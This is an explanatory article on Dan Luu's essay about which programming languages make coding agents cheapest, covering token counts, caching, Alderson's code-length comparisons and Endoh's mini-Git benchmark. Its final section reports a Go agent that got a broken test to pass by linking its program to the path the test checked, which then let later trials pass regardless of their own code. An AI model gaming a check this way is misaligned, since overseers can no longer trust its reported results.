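# Dan Luu on which programming languages suit coding agents best

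## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

*What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, an August 2026 essay by the engineer and blogger Dan Luu, tests a claim that many programmers repeated. They said that an AI system writes software more cheaply in a dynamic language such as Python or Ruby than in a static one such as Rust or Go, because programs in dynamic languages are shorter. Luu gave AI systems two large tasks in many languages, writing a decoder for the Zstandard compression format and rebuilding the document converter Pandoc. The general claim did not hold up, and no single language was best. Two tasks are too few to rank languages, as Luu says, but they are enough to show that a general rule has exceptions.

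Luu once worked as a verification engineer, looking for faults in chip designs. He now writes a blog that gets millions of hits a month, according to *About danluu.com*. In his essays, he tends to settle arguments by measuring something. The programmer Simon Willison noted that for an essay on computer latency, Luu used a 240-frames-a-second camera to time how long a typed letter takes to appear on the screen.

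### Tokens, agents and effort

Language models handle text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or single symbols. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how software converts a request into a list of integers, each standing for an entry in the model's vocabulary, and then converts the integers the model produces back into text. A common word may take one token, while an unusual symbol can take one or several, so a program that looks short may still use many tokens. Providers charge by the token, with a higher rate for what the model writes than for what it reads. Luu used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

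A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. At each step, the model either replies to the user or calls a tool, for example to list files, open one or run the compiler. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. One user request can lead to hundreds of these actions. Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are two widely used harnesses. Luu ran his experiments in Codex.

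Because the model receives the entire conversation again at every step, the tokens it reads add up much faster than the tokens it writes. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After fifty steps the conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 1.275 million. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Prompt caching reduces the effect on the bill, because the provider stores its processing of the unchanged part of the conversation and charges less to reuse it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI takes 90% off the input price for text read from the cache and adds 25% for text written into it. Caching does not change the number of tokens processed, as *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting agents' token use, points out. Studies that count tokens can therefore rank the same two sessions differently from studies that count dollars.

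Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

The effort level sets how much work the model and harness put into a task. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compares raising it to choosing a bigger model, except that the extra computing goes into the answer rather than the training. Luu compared medium, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists as the default, with ultra. Most of the levels above medium give one model longer to reason and check. Ultra also runs four agents in parallel by default, which OpenAI says produces stronger and faster results but uses more tokens.

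### Static and dynamic typing

A type is the kind of thing a value is, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of dates. In a static language a compiler or checker examines the types before the program runs. In a dynamic language the check happens during the run, when the program reaches the operation in question. Here is a function that multiplies a width by a height, in Python, which is dynamic:

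```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height
```

And in Rust, which is static:

```rust
fn area(width: f64, height: f64) -> f64 {
    width * height
}
```

The Rust version declares that both inputs and the result are `f64`, a number that can have a fractional part. Those three declarations account for most of the extra length. Suppose another part of the program passes the text "3" instead of the number 3. Rust's compiler won't build the program and points to the line. Python runs it, and `area("3", 4)` gives the text "3333", because in Python multiplying a text by a whole number repeats it. The mistake may surface much later, in a different file, or go unnoticed and leave the output wrong.

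Static languages need not be long-winded, though. Haskell is also static, and the same function takes one line:

```haskell
area width height = width * height
```

The Haskell compiler works out from the multiplication sign that both inputs have to be numbers, so it rejects the text "3" even if the programmer hasn't declared any types. This is called type inference. Rust also infers types inside functions, but it requires declarations for a function's inputs and result. Martin Alderson, whose blog post is behind much of this debate, found Haskell and F# nearly as compact as the most compact dynamic languages and attributed this to type inference. Programs in dynamic languages can also include some of the extra length, since Python accepts optional type declarations, which a separate checker can examine. An argument based on the tokens that declarations use therefore applies much more to Go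 or Java than to static languages as a class.

### Code length and session cost

Code length is the number of tokens in the finished program. Session cost covers everything that went into producing it: the agent's reading, reasoning and writing, the output of its tools, and its failed attempts.

Reading is often the largest part of a coding agent's bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 tasks taken from real bug reports and found that input drove the cost. For one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they split the bill by phase of work. Re-reading the cached conversation was the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars, even though cached tokens are the cheapest kind. Tool output adds to the conversation that the model re-reads. In a session they traced step by step, the bill jumped when something new entered the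 conversation, such as a freshly opened file, test results or a script the model had just written.

Reasoning is text the model generates for itself before it acts. Providers bill it as output, even when they hide it from the user. Writing includes the final program, discarded drafts, and any scripts the agent made to test them. Retries add to all of these. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on bugs that need edits in several places, compared successful and failed repairs. With Codex, failed repairs used 32.5% more input tokens and 156% more output tokens than successful ones. With Google's Gemini CLI, they used 440% more input tokens. Some of that gap must come from the failed repairs involving harder bugs.

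How compact a language is directly affects how many tokens an agent uses to write and read code, but not how well the model knows the language, how often it gets the syntax wrong, or how long it deliberates. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared the length of finished programs with the total tokens generated on short programming-contest problems. Across three models, the finished file was typically between 4.5% and 8.4% of the tokens the model generated, depending on the language. Finished programs in OCaml, a static language with strong type inference, were about as long as those in Java, with medians of 272 and 276 tokens, but the median OCaml session generated 6,706 tokens and the median Java session 2,972.

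Writing the first version of the code also took a small share of the tokens in ChatDev, a quite different system in which several agents play the roles of a software company. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 small projects through ChatDev and found that this step took 8.6% of the tokens on average, while reviewing the code took 59.4%. ChatDev's agents pass the code back and forth in conversation, which inflates the share spent on review, so these proportions should not be applied to a single agent in Codex.

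Suppose a compact language makes a program 400 tokens shorter. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, the user saves roughly 2.5 cents: 1.2 cents for writing those tokens, 0.25 cents for caching them, and 1 cent for re-reading them over the next fifty steps. One extra step late in a session, when the model has to re-read 50,000 tokens of cached conversation, also costs 2.5 cents before the model writes anything, so a single additional compile error can cancel the saving. In a large existing codebase, a compact language may still save money, because the agent reads far more code than it writes and the language shortens all of it.

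Chance also affects cost. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt every task four times, and a model's most expensive attempt at a task cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest. Differences between languages have to be large, or averaged over many runs, to stand out from this variation.

### Two intuitions about types

The argument for dynamic languages is simple and its arithmetic is sound. Leaving out declarations saves tokens when the agent writes the code and again each time it rereads it. Alderson bases his version on the context window. Long contexts need a lot of memory and code fills much of an agent's window, so compact code should leave room for longer sessions. He estimated that if code made up 80% of the window, working in Haskell or F# could allow a significantly longer session than working in Go or C#. All four of those languages are static, although people cite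 his post for the advantages of dynamic ones.

Other programmers favor typed languages because the compiler catches errors. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) presents types as a safety net for code that the programmer did not write. They appeal for agents because the compiler identifies a faulty line within seconds, so the agent can fix it right away instead of searching for the cause of a strange result ten steps later. Type declarations may also prevent mistakes by narrowing what the model can sensibly write next. A second GitHub post, *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, gives the example of a variable declared as text, which rules out every operation that does not work on text.

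GitHub's main number for this is weaker than it looks because it covers only errors a compiler reports. In its 2025 post, GitHub cites an academic study in which type-check failures made up 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code, and invites readers to imagine 94% of their failures gone. The figure leaves out faulty logic that compiles. It also doesn't measure the work of fixing each error, which adds a compiler message to the conversation and another step for each correction.

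Before he ran anything, Luu gave a 60% chance that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort, because faster feedback from the compiler might help. But he noted, as a reason for doubt, that Codex very often makes exactly the same mistake in Rust and has to go back and fix it. Alderson also counts quick compiler feedback among the benefits of typed languages. The intuition about how much text there is and the one about how many steps the agent needs don't really contradict each other, since a language can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

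### How the claim spread

Luu kept seeing people cite Alderson's post. When he searched Google for "dynamic vs static language token cost", the AI-written summary cited the post and opened with the claim that dynamic languages "generally have a lower LLM token cost" because leaving out type declarations makes code more compact.

The summary left out a good deal. Alderson had counted the tokens in short finished programs from a public collection, with no agent working on them, and had warned readers that this was "not a scientific study", but the summary omitted the warning. It also used the term "token cost", which anyone paying for a coding agent will take to mean the bill for the session, although the figures measured code length. The summary made its comparison with "traditional" statically typed languages, and the word "traditional" may be the only trace of Alderson's findings about Haskell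 and F#. Luu found only one other comparison in circulation, a small experiment with real agents by the programmer Yusuke Endoh, and its results also favoured dynamic languages.

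## Counting tokens in finished programs

Alderson's comparison, *Which programming languages are most token-efficient?*, was online by 12 January 2026. He wanted to know which properties of a programming language will matter once people write little of the code, and thought one might be how little of a model's context its programs take up. To test this he needed the same programs in many languages. Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers post solutions to over a thousand small programming tasks, covers nearly a thousand languages.

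Alderson found a copy of the collection on GitHub and had Claude Code do the analysis. Claude Code suggested a list of popular languages, picked the tasks that had a solution in all 19, and ran those solutions through a community-made port of the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4. A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens. TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, is not on the list because Rosetta Code has few TypeScript solutions.

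Clojure had the shortest solutions, averaging 109 tokens. C had the longest, averaging about 283, or 2.6 times as many. Dynamic languages generally had short solutions, though JavaScript's were the longest among them. Haskell and F# surprised Alderson by using barely more tokens than the best dynamic languages.

Both of those languages are statically typed, so their result weakens the explanation people took from the post. Type declarations also can't account for all of the length of C programs. C has no built-in dictionaries or growable lists, and its programmers manage memory by hand. To count how often each word occurs in a list, a Clojure programmer writes `(frequencies words)`, while a C programmer first has to build a table for the counts or find a library that has one.

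Grouping languages by style might fit the numbers better, since the compact static languages in Alderson's count are the functional ones. *A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code* (Nanz and Furia, 2014) compared 7,087 programs for 745 tasks and grouped eight languages into procedural (C and Go), object-oriented (C# and Java), functional (F# and Haskell) and scripting (Python and Ruby).

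Alderson warned of "many, many potential limits and biases" in the data. Selecting tasks with solutions in 19 languages probably favors easy ones, because volunteers had to find each task worth doing 19 times. The solutions also come from different people, who may have chosen different methods or included more or less code to demonstrate the result. In the averages, these differences appear as differences between languages.

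### Why APL's symbols cost more than J's

After readers asked about APL, a language famous for fitting a whole program on one line, Alderson repeated the count on a smaller set of tasks. APL came fourth, with 110 tokens. Another reader suggested J, a related language, which averaged 70 tokens. Alderson called this nearly half of Clojure's figure, although it is closer to two thirds.

The difference between APL and J comes from how tokenizers build their vocabulary. Most use byte pair encoding, which the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains. The procedure starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats this many thousands of times. A word that is common in code, such as `return`, can end up as one token. The GPT-4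 tokenizer has a vocabulary of 100,277 entries, and its successor has 200,019. A sequence too rare to have its own entry is split into several tokens, so an uncommon character can take two or three.

APL consists largely of uncommon characters. Its symbols come from a handwritten mathematical notation, and many took their shape from what a typewriter could produce by striking one character over another. According to the APL Wiki, the designers of J decided to stay with ASCII, the basic set of letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard. The small program below, shown in both languages, makes a list of five consecutive numbers and reverses it.

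```
⌽⍳5
|.i.5
```

The APL version, on the first line, has three characters and the J version has five. But the APL version takes seven bytes and the J version five, because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses three bytes for each of the two APL symbols and one for each ASCII character. Merges can bring both token counts below these numbers, but a tokenizer's training text contains far more full stops and vertical bars than `⌽` signs, so the tokenizer is more likely to include useful combinations of them.

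A language can therefore look dense to a person and still take many tokens, though the number depends on the tokenizer. Curly quotation marks took two tokens each in GPT-2, while GPT-4o has a token for them, according to *GPTF-8*, a post on the forum LessWrong. APL's symbols would also take fewer tokens if AI companies trained a tokenizer on enough APL. Alderson thought that languages like J might have a future if token efficiency became important, but J did poorly when Luu had agents write a Zstandard decoder in it.

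Counts also change whenever a company replaces its tokenizer. In *15 posts tagged “tokenization”*, Willison (2026) ran one long set of instructions through two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Version 4.6 split it into 5,039 tokens and version 4.7 into 7,335, which is 46% more at the same price per token. Willison also cites an experiment in which GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models all gave identical counts, so they seem to share a tokenizer, which is newer than Alderson's. A new tokenizer could also change the 2.6-fold gap. Its merges depend on the text the company used to build the vocabulary, so there is no reason to expect every language's count to rise by the same proportion.

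### How much of the context is code

Alderson's case for compact languages depends on how much code an agent keeps in its context. He assumed 80%, counting the files it reads, its edits and the listings of changes. Suppose this holds for an agent that works in C, and that the same code would be 2.6 times shorter in another language. The switch leaves the other 20% of the context as it was and divides the code by 2.6:

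0.2 + 0.8 / 2.6 ≈ 0.51

The context shrinks to about 51% of its former size, so a session could run almost twice as long before the window filled up. This is the best case because it compares the two ends of Alderson's ranking, and someone choosing between Python and Go would gain less.

Now suppose that code makes up only 20% of the context. The figure is purely illustrative, but it shows how much depends on the assumption:

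0.8 + 0.2 / 2.6 ≈ 0.88

The context is still 88% of its former size, so the session can be about 14% longer. The rest of the window holds text that changing languages does not shorten much, such as the user's instructions, documentation, test results and the model's explanations.

In *Cutting LLM Token Costs with rtk, headroom, and caveman*, the newsletter writer codepointer analyzed 500 of their own past Claude Code sessions, which provide some evidence on the true share. About 78% of the tool output came from Claude Code's built-in tools rather than from shell commands, and 78% of that was files the agent had opened, so opened files made up about 61% of all tool output. Not every file contains code, and tool output is only part of the context, but the figure also leaves out the code that the model wrote itself. For this one person's work, 80% seems possible but high.

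### Layout

Part of the difference in length between languages comes from how people lay out their code. Indentation, line breaks and spaces around symbols help human readers, but in most languages the compiler ignores them. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens this formatting adds. They took programs in Java, C++, C# and Python with a piece missing from the middle and asked ten models to fill the gap, once with the code in its usual layout and once with all optional spacing removed. They then ran tests on the completed programs.

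Removing the layout cut the tokens in the input code by 24.5% on average. Before the experiment, Pan and colleagues had also removed the layout from a sample of 100,000 source files for each of the three C-style languages, and the savings there were much smaller.

| Language | Tokens saved in the experiment | Tokens saved in source files |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 34.9% | 14.7% |
| C++ | 31.1% | 13.2% |
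| C# | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| Python | 6.5% | 4.0% |

Python saves little because its line breaks and indentation are part of the syntax. They mark where a loop or function ends, which the other three languages do with braces.

With the stripped code, the share of problems the models solved at the first attempt never fell by more than 4.2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. But the models kept writing in the usual layout, so their output contained only about 2.5% fewer tokens than with fully formatted code. Asking them to omit the formatting had mixed results. GPT-4o wrote 27.2% fewer tokens on average and solved as many of the Java, C++ and C# problems as before. Gemini 1.5 also deleted spaces that the syntax needs, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction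 more reliably.

In a comparison of languages, the differences in savings matter more than the average. Suppose a Java program has 1.5 times as many tokens as the same program in Python. If removing the layout from both saves as much as it did in the experiment, the ratio falls to 1.04, so layout accounted for almost all of Python's advantage. If it saves only as much as it did in the source files, the ratio is still 1.33. A programmer who wants shorter input could get some of the benefit without changing language, and Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes the layout for the model and restores it for people.

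By August 2026 programmers were citing the two sets of figures together. Wilson (2026) used both in *Language Plasticity is More Important Than Ever*, a guest post on the official blog of D, a static language. Wilson accepted that dynamic languages often have the lower raw token count, but argued that a declared type specifies which operations are valid, whereas in Python or JavaScript the model may have to spend tokens working this out from the surrounding code. That is plausible, but Wilson gave no measurements and suggested that readers compare the same task in D and in Python or C++.

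### Web frameworks

Alderson soon suspected that the language was the wrong thing to compare. Most programmers build websites with a framework, a package that handles common tasks such as answering requests and reading from a database. For a follow-up post, *Which web frameworks are most token efficient for AI agents*, he had Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, build the same small blog in 19 frameworks. The blog needed a list of posts, a page for each post, a form for writing new ones, a database and some basic styling. He counted the tokens the agent used, so this experiment comes much closer to measuring session cost than the Rosetta Code comparison did.

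The builds used between 26,000 and 74,000 tokens, a 2.9-fold gap, and their order does not match the ranking by code length. ASP.NET Minimal API used the fewest tokens. It uses C#, one of the two languages that Alderson's first post had described as less token-efficient than Haskell or F#. Phoenix, which uses the dynamic language Elixir, used the most. Alderson noticed that the agent used many tokens reading the starter files that Phoenix generates, and he suspected that the model's training data contained too little Phoenix code for it to skip them.

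The size of the framework mattered more than the typing of the language. Minimal frameworks all fell between 26,000 and 29,000 tokens, while full-featured ones ranged from 28,000 for SvelteKit to 74,000 for Phoenix.

Alderson then asked each agent to add categories to its blog, with a menu for choosing one and a way to filter the posts. Most agents needed between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens for the new feature, however many they had used for the first build. Alderson had expected the larger frameworks to need fewer tokens at this stage, since they had already done more of the groundwork, but they did not. The agent working with Go's standard library used many steps on a problem reading dates from the database. The agent working with Spring Boot, a Java framework, left the blog broken because its database changes had not run correctly.

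Each framework got one run, apart from Rails and Laravel, which Alderson restarted because system packages were missing. One unlucky date error can move a framework several places in the ranking, and Alderson wrote that he would ideally repeat every run many times on a much more complex project. Still, the narrow range among the minimal frameworks is hard to reconcile with the idea that a compact language makes a large difference to the bill.

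### Short problems and caveman mode

Luu's main objection to the Rosetta Code figures is that the problems are trivial. A task that takes 70 tokens in J and 109 in Clojure is only a few lines of code. An agent's work on such a problem is mostly writing out the answer, so the answer's length determines how many tokens it uses. On a larger problem, the agent also has to read a specification, plan, test and correct itself.

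He had seen something similar happen with "caveman mode", an add-on for coding agents that tells the model to write tersely, without articles, pleasantries or hedging. Code, commands and error messages stay unchanged. Its creator advertised token savings of 65% in one part of the project's description and 75% in another, along with a threefold gain in speed. Programmers at Luu's company kept recommending it, although the creator had said in an online discussion that it was a joke.

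Luu describes the tests in an earlier essay, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In the first one, GPT-5.5 had to speed up a compression program, with and without caveman mode. The average cost per run changed a great deal as the runs accumulated:

| Runs in each condition | With caveman mode | Without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.10 | $23.10 | 48% |
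| 2 | $12.45 | $40.38 | 69% |
| 50 | $17.97 | $24.21 | 26% |

After two runs, caveman mode appeared to save as much as advertised, and anyone who stopped there might have taken the claim as confirmed. The apparent saving came mostly from a single expensive run without caveman mode, which must have cost almost $58.

After fifty runs, caveman mode was still 26% cheaper on this task, and Luu's statistics make it very unlikely that the difference was due to chance. It was almost certainly cheaper on a second optimization task and probably cheaper when the agent wrote a program to play the card game Lost Cities, but the agents' results on those two tasks were probably worse. When Luu tried more models and effort levels, the pattern became less clear, and he concluded that the average difference was too small to bother with. In his August essay he goes further and says that the big gains "go away"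 on larger problems. His own figures show only that the savings shrink and vary from task to task, though they are still far below 65%.

In *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, found a smaller effect on a wider range of tasks. Claude Code produced 8.5% fewer output tokens across 82 tasks with caveman mode than without it. An earlier trial on ten tasks had shown a 29.5% reduction, which fell to 6.7% when the testers ran the same tasks three times each. Quality did not change measurably. The total bill was 11.6% higher with caveman mode because one task happened to cost $8.29 with it and 33 cents without.

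This is because agents write little prose, and caveman mode leaves alone the code and commands that make up most of their output. In a test on ten questions that called for a written answer, codepointer found that caveman mode halved the length of the reply, even compared with asking for a concise one. The same reduction would have saved an estimated 0.4% of the bill for the 500 real sessions. The saving is much smaller because the bill covers everything the user paid for, not just the written answers. Alderson's 2.6 likewise measures the length of finished programs rather than the total bill.

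A compact language could save more tokens than caveman mode, which shortens only the prose, because code is a bigger part of an agent's work. If the finished file made up 10% of the tokens a model generates, making that file 2.6 times shorter would save about 6% of the output. Shorter drafts would save more, as would shorter files to read in a large codebase. But this estimate holds only if the model reasons just as briefly and makes no more mistakes in the compact language, which counting the tokens in finished programs cannot test.

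## A small version of Git in 15 language setups

The programmer Yusuke Endoh had Claude Code write the same program in 13 languages, a simplified version of Git, the tool most programmers use to record the history of their code. For *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, posted in March 2026, he recorded how long each session took and what it cost, which a count of finished programs leaves out. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest. Endoh wrote in his summary that statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive.

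Endoh helps develop Ruby, the language that came first, as a committer who can change its official code. He asked readers to keep that bias in mind. He also disclosed that Anthropic had given him six months of its Claude Max subscription through a program for open-source developers.

Within a week, RoboRuby's *Ruby AI News* (2026) reported the result under the heading "Ruby's AI Superpowers are Real". InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* repeated the range of 1.4 to 2.6 and called the findings on types perhaps the most useful part for teams choosing how to work with AI.

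### How the experiment worked

Each trial had two phases. In the first, the agent started from an empty folder and wrote four commands: `init`, which sets up a history; `add`, which selects files to save; `commit`, which saves a snapshot of them; and `log`, which lists the snapshots. In the second, it extended the program with `status`, `diff`, `checkout` and `reset`, which show what has changed and return to earlier snapshots. The agent's instructions were to read a specification, implement it and make sure a test script passed.

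The model was Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort. Six of the languages are dynamic (Ruby, Python, JavaScript, Perl, Lua and Scheme) and seven are static (Go, Java, Rust, OCaml, TypeScript, C and Haskell). The other two setups added type checkers. One required fully annotated Python that passed mypy in strict mode, and the other required Ruby with type signatures that passed Steep. Endoh ran each setup 20 times, for a total of 300 programs, or 600 runs if the two phases count separately.

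Endoh wanted to compare languages rather than libraries, so the program needed no outside packages. Git identifies what it stores by a hash, a code calculated from the contents. Only some languages come with the usual hash functions, so his specification used a custom one that every agent had to write. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes an advantage that some languages have in real work, since, as Endoh notes, an agent that can call a library has less code to generate.

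The table gives his averages for both phases together. A turn is one round trip between the harness and the model, or one step of the agent's loop.

| Setup | Typing | Cost | Time | Lines of code | Turns | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | dynamic | $0.36 | 73 s | 219 | 13.0 | 40/40 |
| Python | dynamic | $0.38 | 75 s | 235 | 13.1 | 40/40 |
| JavaScript | dynamic | $0.39 | 81 s | 248 | 13.2 | 40/40 |
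| Go | static | $0.50 | 102 s | 324 | 17.4 | 40/40 |
| Java | static | $0.50 | 115 s | 303 | 18.3 | 40/40 |
| Rust | static | $0.54 | 114 s | 303 | 19.5 | 38/40 |
| Perl | dynamic | $0.55 | 130 s | 315 | 16.7 | 40/40 |
| Python with mypy | dynamic, checked | $0.57 | 125 s | 326 | 21.4 | 40/40 |
| OCaml | static | $0.58 | 128 s | 216 | 20.4 | 40/40 |
| Lua | dynamic | $0.58 | 144 s | 398 | 18.2 | 40/40 |
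| Scheme | dynamic | $0.60 | 131 s | 310 | 19.5 | 40/40 |
| TypeScript | static | $0.62 | 133 s | 310 | 23.5 | 40/40 |
| C | static | $0.74 | 156 s | 517 | 21.9 | 40/40 |
| Haskell | static | $0.74 | 174 s | 224 | 26.7 | 39/40 |
| Ruby with Steep | dynamic, checked | $0.84 | 187 s | 304 | 37.4 | 40/40 |

### The headline against the table

The top of Endoh's range does not come from a static language. Ruby with Steep took 2.6 times as long as plain Ruby, and Ruby with Steep is still Ruby. The slowest static language, Haskell, took 2.4 times as long as Ruby and cost 2.1 times as much. (That 2.6 also has nothing to do with Alderson's 2.6, which compares code length.)

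The dynamic languages further down the table are a bigger problem for the headline. Perl, Lua and Scheme each cost more than Go, Java and Rust. Those three dynamic languages averaged 58 cents and 135 seconds, close to the seven static languages' averages of 60 cents and 132 seconds. So the advantage of dynamic languages in this experiment comes entirely from Ruby, Python and JavaScript.

Some of these gaps could be luck. With 20 trials, the uncertainty of an average is a little under a quarter of the spread between trials, which was 30 to 55 seconds for most languages. The averages are therefore too close to rank Go, Java and Rust, or to separate Perl from Rust. But Ruby's 28-second lead over Go is more than three times the uncertainty in the difference, and so is the 42-second lead of Go, a static language, over Lua, a dynamic one.

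Endoh also wrote that dynamic languages were "consistently faster and more stable", meaning that repeated trials took similar amounts of time. Ruby, Python and JavaScript had standard deviations of only four or five seconds. But Perl, Lua and Scheme had standard deviations of 40 to 44 seconds, more than Go, Java, OCaml or TypeScript.

When a reader asked in the comments why Elixir was missing, Endoh reported two quick runs each of Elixir (dynamic), Kotlin (static) and, for comparison, Ruby. Elixir cost $0.71 and $1.20, Kotlin $0.89 and $0.71, and Ruby $0.38 both times. He thought Elixir and Kotlin "seemed completely inadequate in this benchmark" and hoped to test more languages properly later. Elixir's second run took more than twice as long as its first, 392 seconds against 167, so two runs are too few to estimate its average well. Still, Elixir is another dynamic language that cost much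 more than Ruby in these runs.

### Project files and other causes

Endoh suggests that project configuration files partly explain the top three's lead in the first phase, when the agent started with nothing. A Rust project normally has a `Cargo.toml`, which gives the project's name and settings, and a TypeScript project has a `package.json`. In Ruby, Python or JavaScript, the agent only had to create a single file containing the program.

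Readers can test the idea with his breakdown by phase, because the project already existed in the second phase. The table shows the average time for each phase, with the multiple of Ruby's time in brackets.

| Language | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 33 s | 40 s |
| Go | 48 s (1.4) | 54 s (1.4) |
| Rust | 54 s (1.6) | 60 s (1.5) |
| Java | 64 s (1.9) | 51 s (1.3) |
| TypeScript | 70 s (2.1) | 63 s (1.6) |
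| OCaml | 81 s (2.4) | 47 s (1.2) |
| Perl | 84 s (2.5) | 46 s (1.1) |
| Lua | 96 s (2.9) | 47 s (1.2) |
| C | 65 s (2.0) | 91 s (2.3) |
| Haskell | 74 s (2.2) | 100 s (2.5) |

Java and OCaml nearly caught up once the project was set up. Setup happens only once, so it would hardly matter for a program of 50,000 lines, but it can decide the ranking for one of 200. Setup can't explain all the differences, though. Perl and Lua programs can also be single files, and they were among the slowest in the first phase. Rust needs its project file, yet it barely gained on Ruby in the second phase, and C and Haskell fell further behind.

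Something other than typing must have held up Perl and Lua at the start, possibly the custom hash. Peter Marreck, who commented on the post, thought Elixir had done badly because hash functions often use the fixed-size numbers of lower-level languages, which are awkward to reproduce in Elixir. The same might apply to other dynamic languages, but that is a guess.

Endoh lists the model's familiarity with each language as another possible cause, since Python, Ruby and JavaScript have far more training data than Scheme or Haskell. But Java and C also have plenty of training data, and they did no better than the middle of the table. C had other disadvantages, since its programs were more than twice as long as Ruby's and the agent had to manage memory by hand. The programmer Bruce Hauman suspected that the harness hurt Scheme's results. Models often fail to balance the many nested parentheses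 in Scheme and its relatives, and Hauman argued that people who use these languages with agents install tools to repair the mistakes. As far as he could tell, Claude Code ran without one.

Endoh thinks several of these causes combined and says his experiment can't single one out, which is a much more careful claim than his headline.

### Short programs that cost more

OCaml and Haskell provide the best evidence that short code isn't what made sessions cheap. Their finished programs averaged 216 and 224 lines, about the same as Ruby's 219. But compared with Ruby sessions, OCaml sessions cost 61% more and Haskell sessions cost about twice as much.

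Cost tracked the number of turns the agent took much more closely than the length of the code it delivered. Across the 15 setups, the correlation between cost and turns is about 0.91, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. The correlation between cost and lines of code is about 0.42. Lines are a rough measure of length, because a line of Haskell can contain a lot, but a better measure probably wouldn't track cost as closely as turns do. Some correlation with turns is expected, because the model rereads the conversation at every turn, which adds to the cost.

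In the first phase, Ruby, Python and JavaScript each averaged 6.0 turns. An agent needs about that many to read the specification and tests, write the file, run the tests and report back, so the first version of the program must usually have worked. Haskell averaged 10.3 turns in the first phase and 16.4 in the second.

Endoh's explanation for OCaml and Haskell is that the model spent many tokens on reasoning before it wrote anything, though he says only that this "appears" to be the cause, and his tables don't count reasoning tokens separately. The explanation agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that short OCaml programs took many tokens to produce. Haskell's extra turns suggest that failed attempts also contributed. OCaml is a little different, because most of its delay came in the first phase. The second phase took 47 seconds, close to JavaScript's 45, so the model had mostly dealt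 with whatever it found hard about OCaml by then.

### What a type checker added

Comparing Ruby with Rust doesn't separate the effect of types from the other differences between the languages. Endoh's two extra setups each keep the language the same and add a type checker, so they come closest in the experiment to testing type checking itself. JavaScript and TypeScript are a less exact third pair, since TypeScript also needs project files and usually a compile step.

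| Change | Lines of code | Turns | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python to Python with mypy | +39% | +63% | +68% | +50% |
| JavaScript to TypeScript | +25% | +78% | +64% | +59% |
| Ruby to Ruby with Steep | +39% | +188% | +155% | +133% |

Type checking raised the cost in all three pairs, so Endoh's data supports a version of his claim. On a program this small, it costs at least 50% more to have an agent write code that also passes a type checker.

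The extra text can't be the main reason, because types lengthened the Python and Ruby programs by the same proportion but added far more cost in Ruby. Endoh suspects that the model knows Steep less well than mypy. That would explain why the agent needed 37 turns with Steep and 21 with mypy, since an agent that doesn't know a checker's rules has to learn them from its error messages. InfoQ reported that Endoh thinks the overhead probably comes from the model reasoning about types, but his post suggests reasoning as a cause only for OCaml and Haskell.

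These pairs could measure only the cost of type checking, because plain Python, Ruby and JavaScript passed the tests in every run and left a checker no failures to prevent. Any benefit would have to appear in code the tests didn't reach, or when someone later changes the program. The cost they measure is that of adding a strict checker to a language that works without one. Writing the program in Go, where types are part of the language, cost less than writing it in Python with mypy.

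### The test that looked in the wrong folder

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh noted that both are static languages with unusual concepts. He said this might be a coincidence, but added that types don't prevent all bugs. In the log of one failed Rust run, the agent said the tests were wrong. Endoh thought this was a hallucination, because every other Rust trial had passed the same tests, and InfoQ repeated his explanation.

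The agent was very likely right. When Luu went through the benchmark for his August essay, he found that one of the tests ran a program that did not exist. The layout of the folders was roughly this:

```
generated/
    minigit               (where the faulty test looked)
    minigit-rust-1-v1/
        minigit           (the Rust agent's program)
    minigit-go-1-v1/
        minigit           (the Go agent's program)
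```

In a file path, two dots mean "one folder up". The test should have run `../minigit`, the program the agent had just written. Instead it ran `../../minigit`, one folder too high, where there was nothing, so writing a better program couldn't make the test pass.

The first Go agent got around the problem by creating a link to its own program at the location the test used, which made the test pass. But the link remained after the Go trial ended. From then on, that test ran the first Go agent's program regardless of which language was being tested. A Java or Haskell agent could have passed the test even if its own version of Git would have failed.

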